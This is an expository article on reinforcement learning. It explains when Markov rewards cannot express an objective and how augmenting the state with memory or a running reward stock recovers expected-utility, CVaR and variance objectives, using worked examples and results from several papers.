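# State augmentation as a way to recover objectives that Markov rewards miss

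## When does a reward function fail to express an objective, and how can added memory help?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designer writes a reward rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step. In the standard form, this rule depends only on the current state of the environment and the action the agent takes there. Many objectives don't fit that form because they also depend on what happened earlier, such as leaving by the door you came in through or finishing one job before starting another. The usual fix is state augmentation, in which the designer adds a record of the relevant part of the past to the state so that the reward rule can use it.

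Adding memory to the state fixes the problem fully for some objectives, partly for others, and not at all for a third group. Telling these cases apart requires some definitions.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a starting state (or a probability distribution over starting states). A transition function T(s' | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on s and a, not on how the agent got to s. A Markov reward has the same restriction. It is a number, R(s, a) or R(s, a, s'), that the agent receives at each step.

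A policy is the agent's rule for acting. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, or run: a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of a run is the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If every run ends after a few steps, the designer can set γ = 1 and simply add up the rewards. Chance plays a part in most environments and in some policies, so one policy can produce many different runs. The average return over those runs is the policy's value, J(π), and the agent searches for the policy π with the highest value.

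J sums the rewards over the steps of a run and then averages these sums over runs. Both operations restrict which objectives a reward function can express, and added memory removes only the restriction that comes from summing over steps.

### What it means to express an objective

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Testing this hypothesis requires a definition of a goal that is independent of any reward, and the paper proposes three.

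A task can be a set of acceptable policies. A reward realises the set if all the acceptable policies share the highest value and every other deterministic policy has a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable policy. A task can also be an ordering of policies, which J has to match, or an ordering of trajectories of some fixed length, which the return has to match. An ordering of trajectories can capture detailed preferences, such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

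For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues found examples that no Markov reward realises. In a plain-language summary, they describe a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then both steps must be optimal actions in every cell on the loop. But a robot that steps clockwise in one cell and counterclockwise in the next also takes only optimal actions, and it shuttles between those two cells forever.

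Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general rule behind this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is the optimal set of some Markov reward exactly when it contains all the policies that follow a list of permitted actions for each state, and no others. "Go the same way as before" can't be written as such a list because it links the choice in one cell to the choice in another.

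Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checking which sets a Markov reward could realise. In nearly all settings some of the sets failed, and more failed as the acceptable policies grew more different from one another. The failures clearly aren't limited to hand-picked examples, but these failure rates don't carry over to practice, because random sets are a poor guide to what people want from agents. Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any one task in a known, finite environment, either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

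Skalse and Abate prefer to treat a task as an ordering of policies. They point out that requiring a reward only to make the desired policy optimal is nearly trivial, because any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of 0 when the agent follows it and −1 when it doesn't. Learning algorithms in complex environments rarely reach the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, since it guides the choice among them throughout training. Subramani, Williams and colleagues adopt the same standard in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They add that an ordering is the most sensitive test available, since a set of acceptable policies ignores all differences among the policies inside the set and among those outside it.

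### Adding memory to the state

To augment the state, the designer chooses three things: a set M of memory values, a starting value m₀ in M, and an update rule u. After each step the memory changes to

m' = u(m, s, a, r, s')

so the new value depends on the old value and on what has just happened. The augmented MDP has pairs (s, m) as its states. The environment moves from s to s' with the same probabilities as before, while the memory moves as u dictates:

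T'((s', m') | (s, m), a) = T(s' | s, a) if m' = u(m, s, a, r, s'), and 0 otherwise.

The augmented process is still a Markov decision process, because the next pair (s, m) depends only on the current pair and the action. Ordinary learning algorithms therefore apply to it. A policy chooses actions based on (s, m), and a reward can also depend on the pair. To an observer who sees only s, the policy and reward seem to depend on history.

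The old policies remain available as the policies that ignore m. A reward on pairs therefore gives each of them a value too, and we can judge success by comparing those values with the ranking we wanted.

The memory might hold a running total of reward, a remaining budget, or the state of a finite automaton, as in *Reward Machines* (2020). *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, in which the memory update may be random. The policy depends only on this memory, so the memory must also hold whatever the agent needs from its latest observation. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that keeps a summary of the conversation and revises it after each message, because a user's "yes" means little without the question that came before it.

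The update rule u can use only information that the agent will have. If u depends on the reward r, the agent needs rewards even after training ends, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out. The paper also discusses learning a model that predicts the rewards, so that the agent can update its memory without observing them.

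### One objective in two environments

Suppose an agent can take action a or b in each of two states, s1 and s2, and the objective is to choose different actions in the two states. The four deterministic policies are aa, ab, ba and bb, where the first letter is the action taken in s1 and the second is the action taken in s2. Only ab and ba satisfy the objective.

Suppose first that every run visits s1, then s2, and then ends. Under a Markov reward, the policy that takes x in s1 and y in s2 has the value

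J(xy) = R(s1, x) + γR(s2, y).

Adding up the values of the two acceptable policies gives the same four terms as adding up the values of the two unacceptable ones:

J(ab) + J(ba) = J(aa) + J(bb).

If ab and ba both scored higher than aa and bb, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the objective, even under the looser standard that lets acceptable policies differ in value.

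One bit of memory, m, fixes this by recording the agent's action in s1. The reward function can then give 1 in s2 if the agent's action there differs from the recorded one. The table compares this with a natural attempt without memory, which gives 1 for a in s1 and 1 for b in s2 (with γ = 1).

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value without memory | Value with one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | yes | 2 | 1 |
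| ba | yes | 0 | 1 |
| aa | no | 1 | 0 |
| bb | no | 1 | 0 |

The reward with one bit of memory also works for stochastic policies. If the agent takes a with probability p in s1 and, independently, with probability q in s2, its value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is the probability that the two actions differ. The augmented MDP also allows new policies, in which the action in s2 depends on the action taken in s1. For example, an agent that flips a fair coin in s1 and then takes the opposite action in s2 always succeeds, whereas one that ignores the memory and flips a fair coin in each state succeeds half the time.

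Now change the environment and keep the objective. Each run starts in s1 or in s2, with probability ½ each. The agent acts once and the run ends. The value of a policy becomes

J(xy) = ½R(s1, x) + ½R(s2, y)

and again J(ab) + J(ba) = J(aa) + J(bb). This time memory doesn't help. When the agent makes its only choice, the memory still has its starting value, so the augmented MDP offers the agent nothing new. Could the designer wait until the end and pay according to a complete record of the run? The record contains one state and one action. There are four possible records, the designer can attach any number to each, and the equation still holds.

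The difficulty is that a run in which the agent takes a in s1 looks the same whether the policy is aa or ab. The objective depends on what the agent would have done in the state it didn't visit. Memory connects the steps of one run, but here the designer needs to connect different runs, and the average over runs keeps them apart. (A memory that persists from one run to the next would join the runs into one longer run, which is a different decision process.)

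Abel and colleagues use nearly the same objective in their own impossibility proof. They call it XOR, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the proof's two-step trajectories, the agent acts in one state and then the other, regardless of its first action, so their example matches the environment in which one bit is enough. They also prove that XOR stays inexpressible under any choice of transition function or discount factor. This is consistent with the one-bit solution because they hold the set of states fixed throughout, which rules out adding the bit. In their appendix, they leave to future work the question of whether history-based rewards would require a change of state space.

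Whether memory helps can therefore depend on how one reads an instruction. Another of Abel and colleagues' inexpressible tasks is "always move the same direction" in a grid, where the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the instruction applies to each run, the task needs a memory with five values, one for each possible first direction and one for "not yet moved". The designer can then penalize the agent every time it departs from its first direction. If the instruction instead means that only those four policies are acceptable, it also rules out a policy that moves right along the starting row but would move up in some cell it never enters. This policy's histories never include that cell, so no memory can make the reward distinguish it from always moving right. Abel and colleagues give a similar two-state example, in which two policies differ only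 in an unreachable state.

### Three senses in which augmentation can succeed

In the strongest sense, a reward on the pairs (s, m) expresses an objective if it ranks all policies in the same order as the objective does. The one-bit reward does this when every run visits both states. An agent that stops learning early then still has a correct measure of how well it is doing, as Skalse and Abate require.

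A reward succeeds in a weaker sense if it makes the desired policy optimal but ranks other policies wrongly. In the environment with random starts, suppose the reward is 1 for a in s1, 1 for b in s2, and 0 otherwise. Then ab has value 1, aa and bb have value ½, and ba has value 0. A perfect learner ends up with ab, which is acceptable, but the reward misleads an imperfect learner because it ranks ba, which is equally acceptable, below the unacceptable aa and bb. A reward of this kind always exists for a deterministic policy on pairs, since we can give 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it. That is little use to a designer who doesn't know the policy yet and wants a way to get from the objective to the reward without solving the problem first.

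The weakest sense is that the policies on pairs include an optimum, but the agent has to find it by some means other than maximising a single reward. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, an agent twice places a token in one of two jars, and the objective is to maximise the smaller of the two jars' average totals. Without memory, a deterministic policy puts both tokens in the same jar and scores 0. With one bit that records the first choice, the agent can put one token in each jar and score 1. But even with the bit, no reward reproduces the objective's scores. Suppose an agent flips a coin to pick a jar and then puts both tokens there. Each jar averages one token, so the objective scores this agent 1. Any reward gives it the average of the values of "both in the left jar" and "both in the right jar". The objective scores each of those 0, so a reward that matched those scores would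 also give the coin-flipping agent 0 instead of 1.

In a case this small, one can see the best policy and then write a reward for it, but a large problem requires a different search method. For objectives that are smooth functions of several average returns, Skalse and Abate suggest adjusting the policy's parameters along the objective's gradient.

### How small can the memory be?

Memory can always store the full history. Let M be the set of all histories and let u append the latest step. As Kar and colleagues note, an agent with this memory can imitate any history-dependent policy. If runs have a bounded length, the designer can also wait until the last step and assign any number to the whole run. No other memory can express more objectives than the full history. Subramani and colleagues call objectives of this type "functions from trajectories to reals", and a reward with memory cannot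 express a ranking outside this type.

Using the full history as memory is difficult because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With ten states and four actions, an agent about to make its tenth choice could have any of up to 10¹⁰ × 4⁹ histories, or about 2.6 quadrillion. It would almost never see the same history twice, so it could learn very little about any of them from experience. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards, and Kar and colleagues describe the practical goal as a much smaller set of memory values that still allows high reward.

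Two histories that end in the same state can share a memory value if the objective treats every possible continuation of them alike. In the two-state example, taking b in s2 meets the objective only if the first action was a, so the memory needs at least one bit to record which action came first. If the run instead has ten states in a fixed order, with two actions in each, the agent can reach the tenth state by 2⁹ = 512 different sequences of actions. One bit is still enough if the objective requires only that the first and last actions differ, because the eight choices in between don't affect whether it is met. If the objective is instead to take a exactly as often as b, every choice matters but their order doesn't. The memory can then be a running count, and the number of values it needs grows with the length of the run.

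## Which objectives become ordinary rewards once the agent tracks what it has earned?

A running total of reward is enough memory for a large family of objectives. The designer already has a reward that measures something useful, such as money earned or apples picked, but doesn't just want the highest average total. They may want to avoid low totals, pass a threshold or hit an exact number. Each of these objectives is an expected utility of the return, E[f(G)], for some fixed function f.

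### Why the original states are not enough

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, a common model of risk aversion. It has one choice left, between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. If it has earned nothing so far, the sure reward gives a utility of 1 and the gamble gives about 0.87 on average. If it has already earned 9, the sure reward gives √10 ≈ 3.16 and the gamble gives (√9 + √12)/2 ≈ 3.23 on average. The right choice depends on past earnings, which the state may not record.

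Skalse and Abate consider two Markov rewards on the same states and actions, with the same discount factor γ ≥ 0.5. They prove that if the returns G₁ and G₂ rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then G₁ = bG₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b > 0. So if f is increasing, f(G) can be the return of a Markov reward only when f only rescales and shifts G. This rules out the exponential, logarithmic, quadratic and power utilities that economists use for risk aversion.

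The environment from the previous section in which every run visits s1 and then s2 shows the reason on a small scale. Let action a pay 0 and action b pay 1 in both states, without discounting. Any Markov reward satisfies J(aa) + J(bb) = J(ab) + J(ba), and the four policies earn totals of 0, 2, 1 and 1. A Markov reward that expresses f therefore requires

f(0) + f(2) = 2f(1).

The second unit must be worth exactly as much as the first. A square-root utility does not meet this condition, and neither does one that peaks at a total of 1.

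Skalse and Abate's theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return because each state identifies the path that led to it. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would stop working in a different one.

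They leave open whether the theorem needs γ ≥ 0.5, but it does need some lower limit. For example, when γ = 0.2, a reward with the values 0, 0.5 and 1 on three state-action pairs and a reward with the values 0, 0.4 and 1 on the same pairs give returns that rank every run identically, yet neither return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. The rankings match because the first step at which two runs differ always decides which return is larger. The difference at that step is at least 0.4, and all later steps together can offset at most 0.25. The limit matters little in practice, where γ is typically at least 0.9.

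### Paying for each change in utility

Now add a stock c to the state. It starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and without discounting it grows by each reward r that the agent receives. In place of r, the designer pays the agent

f(c + r) − f(c),

which is the change in utility that r brings about. Over a run of n steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

[f(c₁) − f(c₀)] + [f(c₂) − f(c₁)] + … + [f(cₙ) − f(cₙ₋₁)] = f(c₀ + G) − f(c₀).

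The last term is the same for every policy, so this reward ranks all policies by E[f(c₀ + G)]. Augmentation succeeds here in the strongest of the three senses. In the square-root example, an agent that has earned 9 now gets 0.16 for the sure reward and an average of 0.23 for the gamble, so an ordinary learning algorithm would pick the gamble.

Bäuerle and Ott introduced the stock in 2011 for a single objective, conditional value-at-risk. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) applies it to many. In one example, an agent should collect exactly three apples. The stock starts at −3, and each apple adds 1 to it. With f(x) = −|x|, the telescoping reward is +1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for each one after that. To change the target to two apples, the designer only has to start the stock at −2. An agent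 that has trained with many starting stocks can therefore switch between targets without further training.

### Several rewards at once

The stock can also be a list of totals, one for each of several rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* gives a two-step example. The first step gives the reward vector (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between the same two vectors. The utility is the smaller of the two totals.

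An agent that sees what it has earned picks the payment it hasn't yet received, so every run ends with (4, 4) and a utility of 4. The state is the same whichever payment came first, so an agent that sees only the state picks the same payment again half the time, even if it randomises. Those runs end with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and a utility of 0, which lowers its average utility to 2.

The telescoping reward solves this problem too. It is 0 for the first step, since the smaller total is still 0. It is then 4 if the agent evens out the totals and 0 if it doesn't.

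This is a per-run criterion, meaning that it applies the utility to each run and then averages. Averaging the totals first can give a different result. If an agent without memory flips a coin in the second step, both totals average 4 over many runs, so the smaller average is 4 even though half the runs end with a utility of 0. The jar example in the previous section used the smaller average as its criterion, which no reward could express. An agent doesn't need memory for a per-run criterion if it always reaches a given state with the same accumulated rewards, for instance because all rewards come on the last step.

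Homeostasis, the regulation of an animal's internal state, fits the same scheme. In a 2011 model by Keramati and Gutkin, an animal acts to reduce its "drive", the distance between its internal state and an ideal one. The stock can hold the current deviations from the ideal, say in food and water, and f is minus their distance from zero. The telescoping reward rewards each reduction in that distance. As Ávila Pires and colleagues point out, Keramati and Gutkin designed exactly this reward for their model. A variant of f penalises only deficits, so a well-fed animal has no reason to make itself hungry again.

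### What discounting changes

With γ < 1, a reward at step t adds only γᵗr to the return. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore change the stock's update to

c' = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps the stock on the same scale as the rewards still to come. If Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards, then cₜ + Gₜ = (c₀ + G₀)/γᵗ. For example, suppose γ = ½ and the agent is 1 short of its target. After one step without reward it needs 2 to close the gap, and after two it needs 4.

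The agent thus faces a rescaled version of its original problem at every step. The rescaling does no harm if f ranks gambles in the same order after all the amounts shrink by the factor γ. Ávila Pires and colleagues express this as a condition on f. For some α between 0 and 1, and for every x,

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0).

Their theorem then turns the objective into an ordinary discounted reward. The designer pays

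αf(c') − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

at each step and uses α as the discount factor. Because γc' = c + r, the condition on f makes this equal to f(c + r) − f(c). The formula from the undiscounted case survives, and only the discount factor changes.

The discounted sum of the new rewards still telescopes. We can assume f(0) = 0 without loss of generality, because the designer can subtract a constant from f. After n steps, the sum is αⁿf(cₙ) − f(c₀). The condition implies that αⁿf(cₙ) = f(γⁿcₙ), and γⁿcₙ is c₀ plus the discounted rewards so far. If the run ends after n steps, the total is f(c₀ + G) − f(c₀), as before.

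For runs that never end, the theorem also requires f to be Lipschitz, meaning a change of size d in the return changes f by at most a fixed multiple of d. For runs of bounded length, a bound on the average size of the new rewards is enough.

Dividing by γ changes every stock except zero, so the designer chooses c₀ to put the target at zero. The table shows the result for a target g.

| Objective | f(x) | c₀ | α | Does the theorem cover endless runs? |
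|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land close to g | −\|x\| | −g | γ | yes |
| Keep the shortfall below g small | min(x, 0) | −g | γ | yes |
| Keep the squared distance to g small | −x² | −g | γ² | no, f is not Lipschitz |
| Exceed g as often as possible | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | −g | 1 | no, f jumps at 0 |
| Maximise an exponential utility | −e⁻ˣ | 0 | none | no, f fails the condition |

The theorem has a converse. If an objective is not an expected utility, or if f fails the condition, no reward based on this stock reproduces the objective in every environment. (Dynamic programming can still handle some objectives that are not expected utilities, for example on the "lifted" MDP of *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025).)

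The condition on f is unnecessary if the agent stores different information. According to Ávila Pires and colleagues, Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) store both the discounted reward accumulated so far, y, and the current weight, w = γᵗ. The designer can then set the reward to f(y + wr) − f(y), without further discounting. These rewards telescope for every f, and if f is continuous, the method also works for endless runs. The drawback is that the second variable works as a clock, so the agent has to learn what to do at each time as well as at each total.

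### Why a threshold is harder than a hinge

The hinge function min(x, 0) falls in proportion to the shortfall and is flat above the target. A threshold function depends only on whether the agent exceeds the target. The telescoping reward works for both in runs of bounded length. As worded, the theorem excludes the threshold when γ < 1, because it then requires α < 1, but the same sum works with α = 1 if every run ends by a fixed step.

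The telescoping reward can fail when a run never ends. Suppose γ = ½ and the agent receives 1 at the first step and −1 at every later step. Its return is exactly 0, which doesn't exceed a threshold of 0. But its running discounted total is above 0 after every step, so the agent receives a telescoping reward of 1 for success that is never subtracted.

Planning can also fail. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider an agent that chooses forever between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and that succeeds if its return exceeds 0. Taking the action worth 1 once is enough, so the agent can always delay it by another step and still succeed. An algorithm that picks each action assuming the agent will act well afterwards may therefore postpone success forever. With a hinge utility, by contrast, events far in the future have little effect on the utility because discounting shrinks their effect on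 the return.

The designer can replace the threshold with a hinge if some policy is certain to reach the target, because the expected shortfall is zero exactly when the agent always reaches it. Otherwise the two objectives can rank policies differently. For example, one policy might always fall short by 1, while another falls short by 10 half the time and reaches the target the other half. The first is better under the hinge, with an average shortfall of 1 against 5, but the second is better under the threshold because only it ever reaches the target.

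### Exponential utility needs no stock

Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that no Markov reward on the original states expresses exponential utility. It would be natural to conclude that the agent needs a stock, but without discounting it doesn't. Let f(x) = −e⁻ˣ. If the agent has earned c so far and will earn G from now on, then

f(c + G) = e⁻ᶜ f(G).

Past earnings multiply the utility of every possible future by the same positive number, so they can't change which action is best. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a gamble on 0 or 3, the sure reward has a utility of −0.37 and the gamble −0.52. Past earnings of 9 multiply both by e⁻⁹, so the sure reward still has the higher utility.

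Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, study which objectives an agent can optimise by working backwards from the end of a run without adding anything to the state. They write exponential utility as (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)], where a negative λ makes the agent averse to risk and a positive λ makes it seek risk. If R(s, a) is a fixed number, the value of an action at step t is

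Qₜ(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σₛ' T(s' | s, a) exp(λ maxₐ' Qₜ₊₁(s', a')).

The usual calculation averages the values of the possible next states. This one uses an exponential average instead and does not include the stock.

Marthe and colleagues also prove that, in undiscounted runs of fixed length, the only continuous objectives that such a calculation always optimises exactly are the mean, the exponential utilities, and objectives that rank return distributions in the same way as one of these. This is because the agent's preference between two futures must stay the same when the same amount is added to both. Whether a sum of rewards can express an objective is therefore a separate question from whether the agent needs to remember its earnings. Exponential utility can't be expressed as a sum of rewards on the original states, but the agent doesn't need to remember its earnings to optimise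 it.

With discounting, the agent needs to know the time step, because returns from step t onward are weighted by γᵗ. The effective risk parameter is therefore λγᵗ, so the agent becomes less sensitive to risk as the run goes on.

### Record the actual rewards, not their averages

Programmers often simplify a reward R(s, a, s') by replacing it with its average over the possible next states. This leaves the expected return unchanged, but Ma and Yu (2018) warn in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that it changes the distribution of returns and any objective that depends on more than the mean.

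They use the example of a small warehouse. If it is empty and the manager orders two units, the order costs 8. Customers then buy zero, one or two units at 8 each, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the reward is −8, 0 or 8, with an average of 0. The simplified model always gives a reward of 0, which removes the 25% chance of a loss. Under a hinge utility at zero, the expected utility of this step is −2 with the real reward and 0 with the simplified one.

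The stock must therefore add up the rewards that actually arrive. In the example with two totals, averaging the first payment would give (2, 2) in every run, so the agent couldn't tell which payment it had received. Once the stock tracks the actual rewards, the designer can average the telescoping reward for each combination of state, stock and action, because only its expected sum matters.

Ma and Yu build a larger process for algorithms and formulas that accept only a fixed reward for each state. Each state in the new process records the latest transition and the reward it produced. The agent collects that reward one step late, and dividing by γ corrects for the delay. They prove that every policy in the original process has a counterpart in the new one with the same distribution of returns.

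### Experiments with a stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the stock with an agent called DηN (Deep η-Networks). It builds on DQN, an algorithm whose neural network estimates the average return of each action. DηN's network also takes the stock as an input, and it estimates the whole distribution of future returns. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average of f(c + future return). Because DηN doesn't use the telescoping reward, the experiments show whether a network can learn to act on a stock, but not how well an ordinary agent would learn from that reward.

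The first tests used 4×4 grids, most with γ = 0.997. In one grid, a corner cell gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1 each time the agent entered or stayed there, and f was −|x|. The researchers trained the agent 30 times with random starting stocks, then used the starting stock to request particular returns. For eight targets between −8 and 7, the average error was at most 0.15. Some of this error was unavoidable because discounting makes some exact targets unreachable. When the researchers requested returns that the agent had already produced, it missed by about 0.03 at most.

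In a second grid, one cell gave a reward of 2 and the discount factor γ was ½. The agent hit target returns from 1 down to 0.06 with errors that round to zero. It did this by choosing when to collect rewards, since each step of waiting halves what a reward adds to the return.

A third test rewarded the agent only for exceeding a high mark. The riskiest path offered three gambles, each with an equal chance of giving a reward of 1.5 or nothing. The agent reached the maximum, about 4.5, in roughly one run in eight, which matches the chance of winning all three gambles. The chance of losing all three is also one in eight, but the agent ended with nothing in only about 3% of runs, because the stock changed its behaviour after a lost gamble. Once the mark was out of reach, all actions had the same utility, so the agent moved at random and often landed on safer cells.

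In a risk-averse test, the agent also sometimes failed because errors in the estimated returns made all actions look equally good at the start. While it moved at random, repeated division by γ made its negative stock more negative, until no future reward could offset it.

The DηN agent had more trouble when it had to finish quickly while also reaching a minimum total. Ávila Pires and colleagues weighted each unit of shortfall as heavily as 50 steps. With a minimum of 1, the best policy needs at most 8 steps, but the agent took 11.6 on average. With a minimum of −6, it could have taken a three-step shortcut that lowered its total, but it rarely did. They suspected that the heavy weight magnified small errors in the estimated shortfall. When they raised the weight to 500, which should barely affect an ideal agent, DηN became even more cautious, as they had predicted.

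The hardest test was the video game Pong, in which the agent had to produce a requested score difference instead of winning by as much as possible. For a negative target, it had to let its opponent score. The researchers cut each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because by then a point adds only about 0.32 to the discounted return and the agent has little influence left. Across 12 training runs, the average error was between 0.14 and 0.29 for targets from −4 to 2. For a target of 4, the agent reached only 2.26.

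The researchers couldn't reproduce these results without a technique called stock editing. The ball and paddles move the same way whatever the stock is, so the researchers could take a recorded stretch of play, give it a different starting stock and recompute the later ones. Each recording then served as practice for many targets. They suspect that the agent failed at 4 because the recordings held too few examples of such high scores, and stock editing can't add more.

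## How can conditional value-at-risk and variance be optimised through a family of augmented problems?

The stock turns an objective E[f(G)] into an ordinary reward when the designer can fix f in advance. Two common risk measures, variance and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), don't have this form. Variance is the average squared distance between the return and its mean. CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, so with τ = 0.05 it is the average of the worst 5% of runs.

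Suppose one policy always returns 0, another always returns 10, and a third flips a fair coin at the start to decide which of the two to follow. Any expected utility gives the third policy the average of the other two policies' scores, but variance and CVaR do not. The variances of the three policies are 0, 0 and 25. Their CVaRs at τ = ½ are 0, 10 and 0, because the worst half of the third policy's runs all return 0.

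An agent can find the policy with the highest CVaR, or the best trade-off between mean and variance, if the designer adds one parameter to the problem. For each fixed value of that parameter, the objective is an expected utility.

### Choosing a target

Let g be a target return, and write (g − G)₊ for the shortfall, which is g − G if the run ends below the target and 0 otherwise. Then

CVaR(G) = max over g of { g − E(g − G)₊/τ }.

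Raising the target g slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and increases the shortfall by that amount in every run that ends below g. This increases the objective as long as less than a fraction τ of runs end below g. The best target is therefore the return that separates the worst fraction τ of runs from the rest. At that target, E(g − G)₊/τ is the average shortfall among the worst runs, and subtracting it from g gives their average return.

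Variance has a similar formula. Since E(G − g)² = Var(G) + (E[G] − g)²,

−Var(G) = max over g of { −E(G − g)² },

and the best target is the mean.

For a fixed g, the agent maximises the first formula by minimising the expected shortfall, and the second by minimising the expected squared distance to g. Both objectives are expected utilities from the previous section, with a stock that starts at −g. The designer wants to maximise over both policies and targets, and the two maximisations can be done in either order. So the agent can first find the best policy for each g (the inner problem), and the designer can then pick the g with the highest score (the outer problem).

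The inner problems differ only in their starting stock, so an agent that has learned to act well from every starting stock has solved all of them.

### A gamble that depends on the first reward

Suppose the first reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 12 with equal probability. The original state doesn't include the first reward. The agent maximises CVaR with τ = ½.

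| Policy | Possible returns | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 4 | 4, 14 (½ each) | 4 |
| Always gamble | 0, 10, 12, 22 (¼ each) | 5 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 0, 12 (¼ each), 14 (½) | 6 |
| Gamble only after 10 | 4 (½), 10, 22 (¼ each) | 4 |

The best policy depends on the first reward, and an agent that doesn't remember that reward can't do as well by randomising. If it gambles with probability q, the worst half of its runs consists of the returns 0, 4 and 10, with probabilities q/4, (1 − q)/2 and q/4. The average return over that half is 4 + q, which is at most 5.

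With g = 12, the stock in the inner problem starts at −12. After a first reward of 0, the agent is 12 short. The sure 4 would leave it 8 short. The gamble would leave it either 12 short or exactly on target, an average shortfall of 6, so it gambles. After a first reward of 10, the agent is 2 short. The sure 4 would close the gap, while the gamble would leave an average shortfall of 1, so it takes the sure 4. The expected shortfall is ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3, and the score is 12 − 3/½ = 6.

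Here are the results for several targets.

| Target g | Best choice after 0 | Best choice after 10 | Expected shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | sure 4 | either | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | sure 4 | either | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | gamble | either | 2.5 | 5 |
| 12 | gamble | sure 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 16 | gamble | sure 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | gamble | gamble | 9.5 | 1 |

The score peaks at 6 for every target from 12 to 14. With g = 16 the agent follows the same policy as with g = 12 but scores only 4, because 16 does not maximise that policy's score. A policy's CVaR is its maximum score over all targets, so a poor choice of target can underestimate the CVaR but cannot overestimate it.

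### Bäuerle and Ott's theorem

In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), Bäuerle and Ott proved that this procedure works in general. They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so their threshold is the level above which costs count, and they update it the same way as the stock. Their proof requires bounded costs and some continuity conditions that matter only when there are infinitely many states or actions.

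Under these conditions, a best starting threshold exists, and the optimal policy for the inner problem with that threshold also optimises CVaR over all policies, including those that use the full history. This policy doesn't randomise, and it depends only on the current state, the current threshold and, in runs of fixed length but not in endless discounted runs, the time step.

Bäuerle and Ott illustrate the theorem with a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. Before each game she bets any whole number of units she has. They computed optimal policies for twelve values of τ and simulated each policy 100,000 times. When CVaR covered the worst 87.7% of outcomes, the best policy was to bet everything every time, which ends with either 160 units or nothing. When it covered only the worst 2.5%, the best policy was never to bet. For the worst 50.8%,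 the best policy averaged 12.31 units in those outcomes, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for betting everything. (The gambler's capital already records her winnings, so for a fixed target she doesn't need a separate stock.)

An agent can lose the benefit of such a plan if it reconsiders along the way. In the two-step example, suppose the agent gets 0 and then chooses the action with the higher CVaR from that point on, with τ = ½. It takes the sure reward, which has a CVaR of 4, over the gamble, which has a CVaR of 0. It also takes the sure reward after getting 10, so its CVaR as judged from the start falls from 6 to 4. Economists call this time inconsistency.

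Bäuerle and Ott point out that the problem disappears if the decision maker fixes the threshold instead of τ. With g = 12, an agent that has received 0 still has 12 to go, and gambling is still the best way to reduce its expected shortfall. The plan chosen at the start remains optimal at every later step for the updated target. The cost is that the designer has to express the attitude to risk as a target. It corresponds to a particular τ only for the situation at the start. (The next section covers agents that carry a risk level instead of a target.)

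### Searching for the target

The inner problem is an ordinary decision problem, but the outer one can be hard to optimise. Bäuerle and Ott note that in their cost version the score need not be a convex function of the threshold, which means it need not be concave when the agent maximises rewards. The two-step example shows this. The score is 4 for every target from 4 to 8 and then rises to 6, so a local search that starts at a target of 6 finds no improvement in either direction and may stop there.

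A grid search avoids this trap. It only has to cover the range of possible returns, because the best target always lies within it. The search also relies on a limit to how fast the score can rise between grid points. If the target g rises by 1, the expected shortfall rises by between 0 and 1, so the score rises by at most 1. The score at the grid point just below the best target is therefore lower than the best score by at most the grid spacing.

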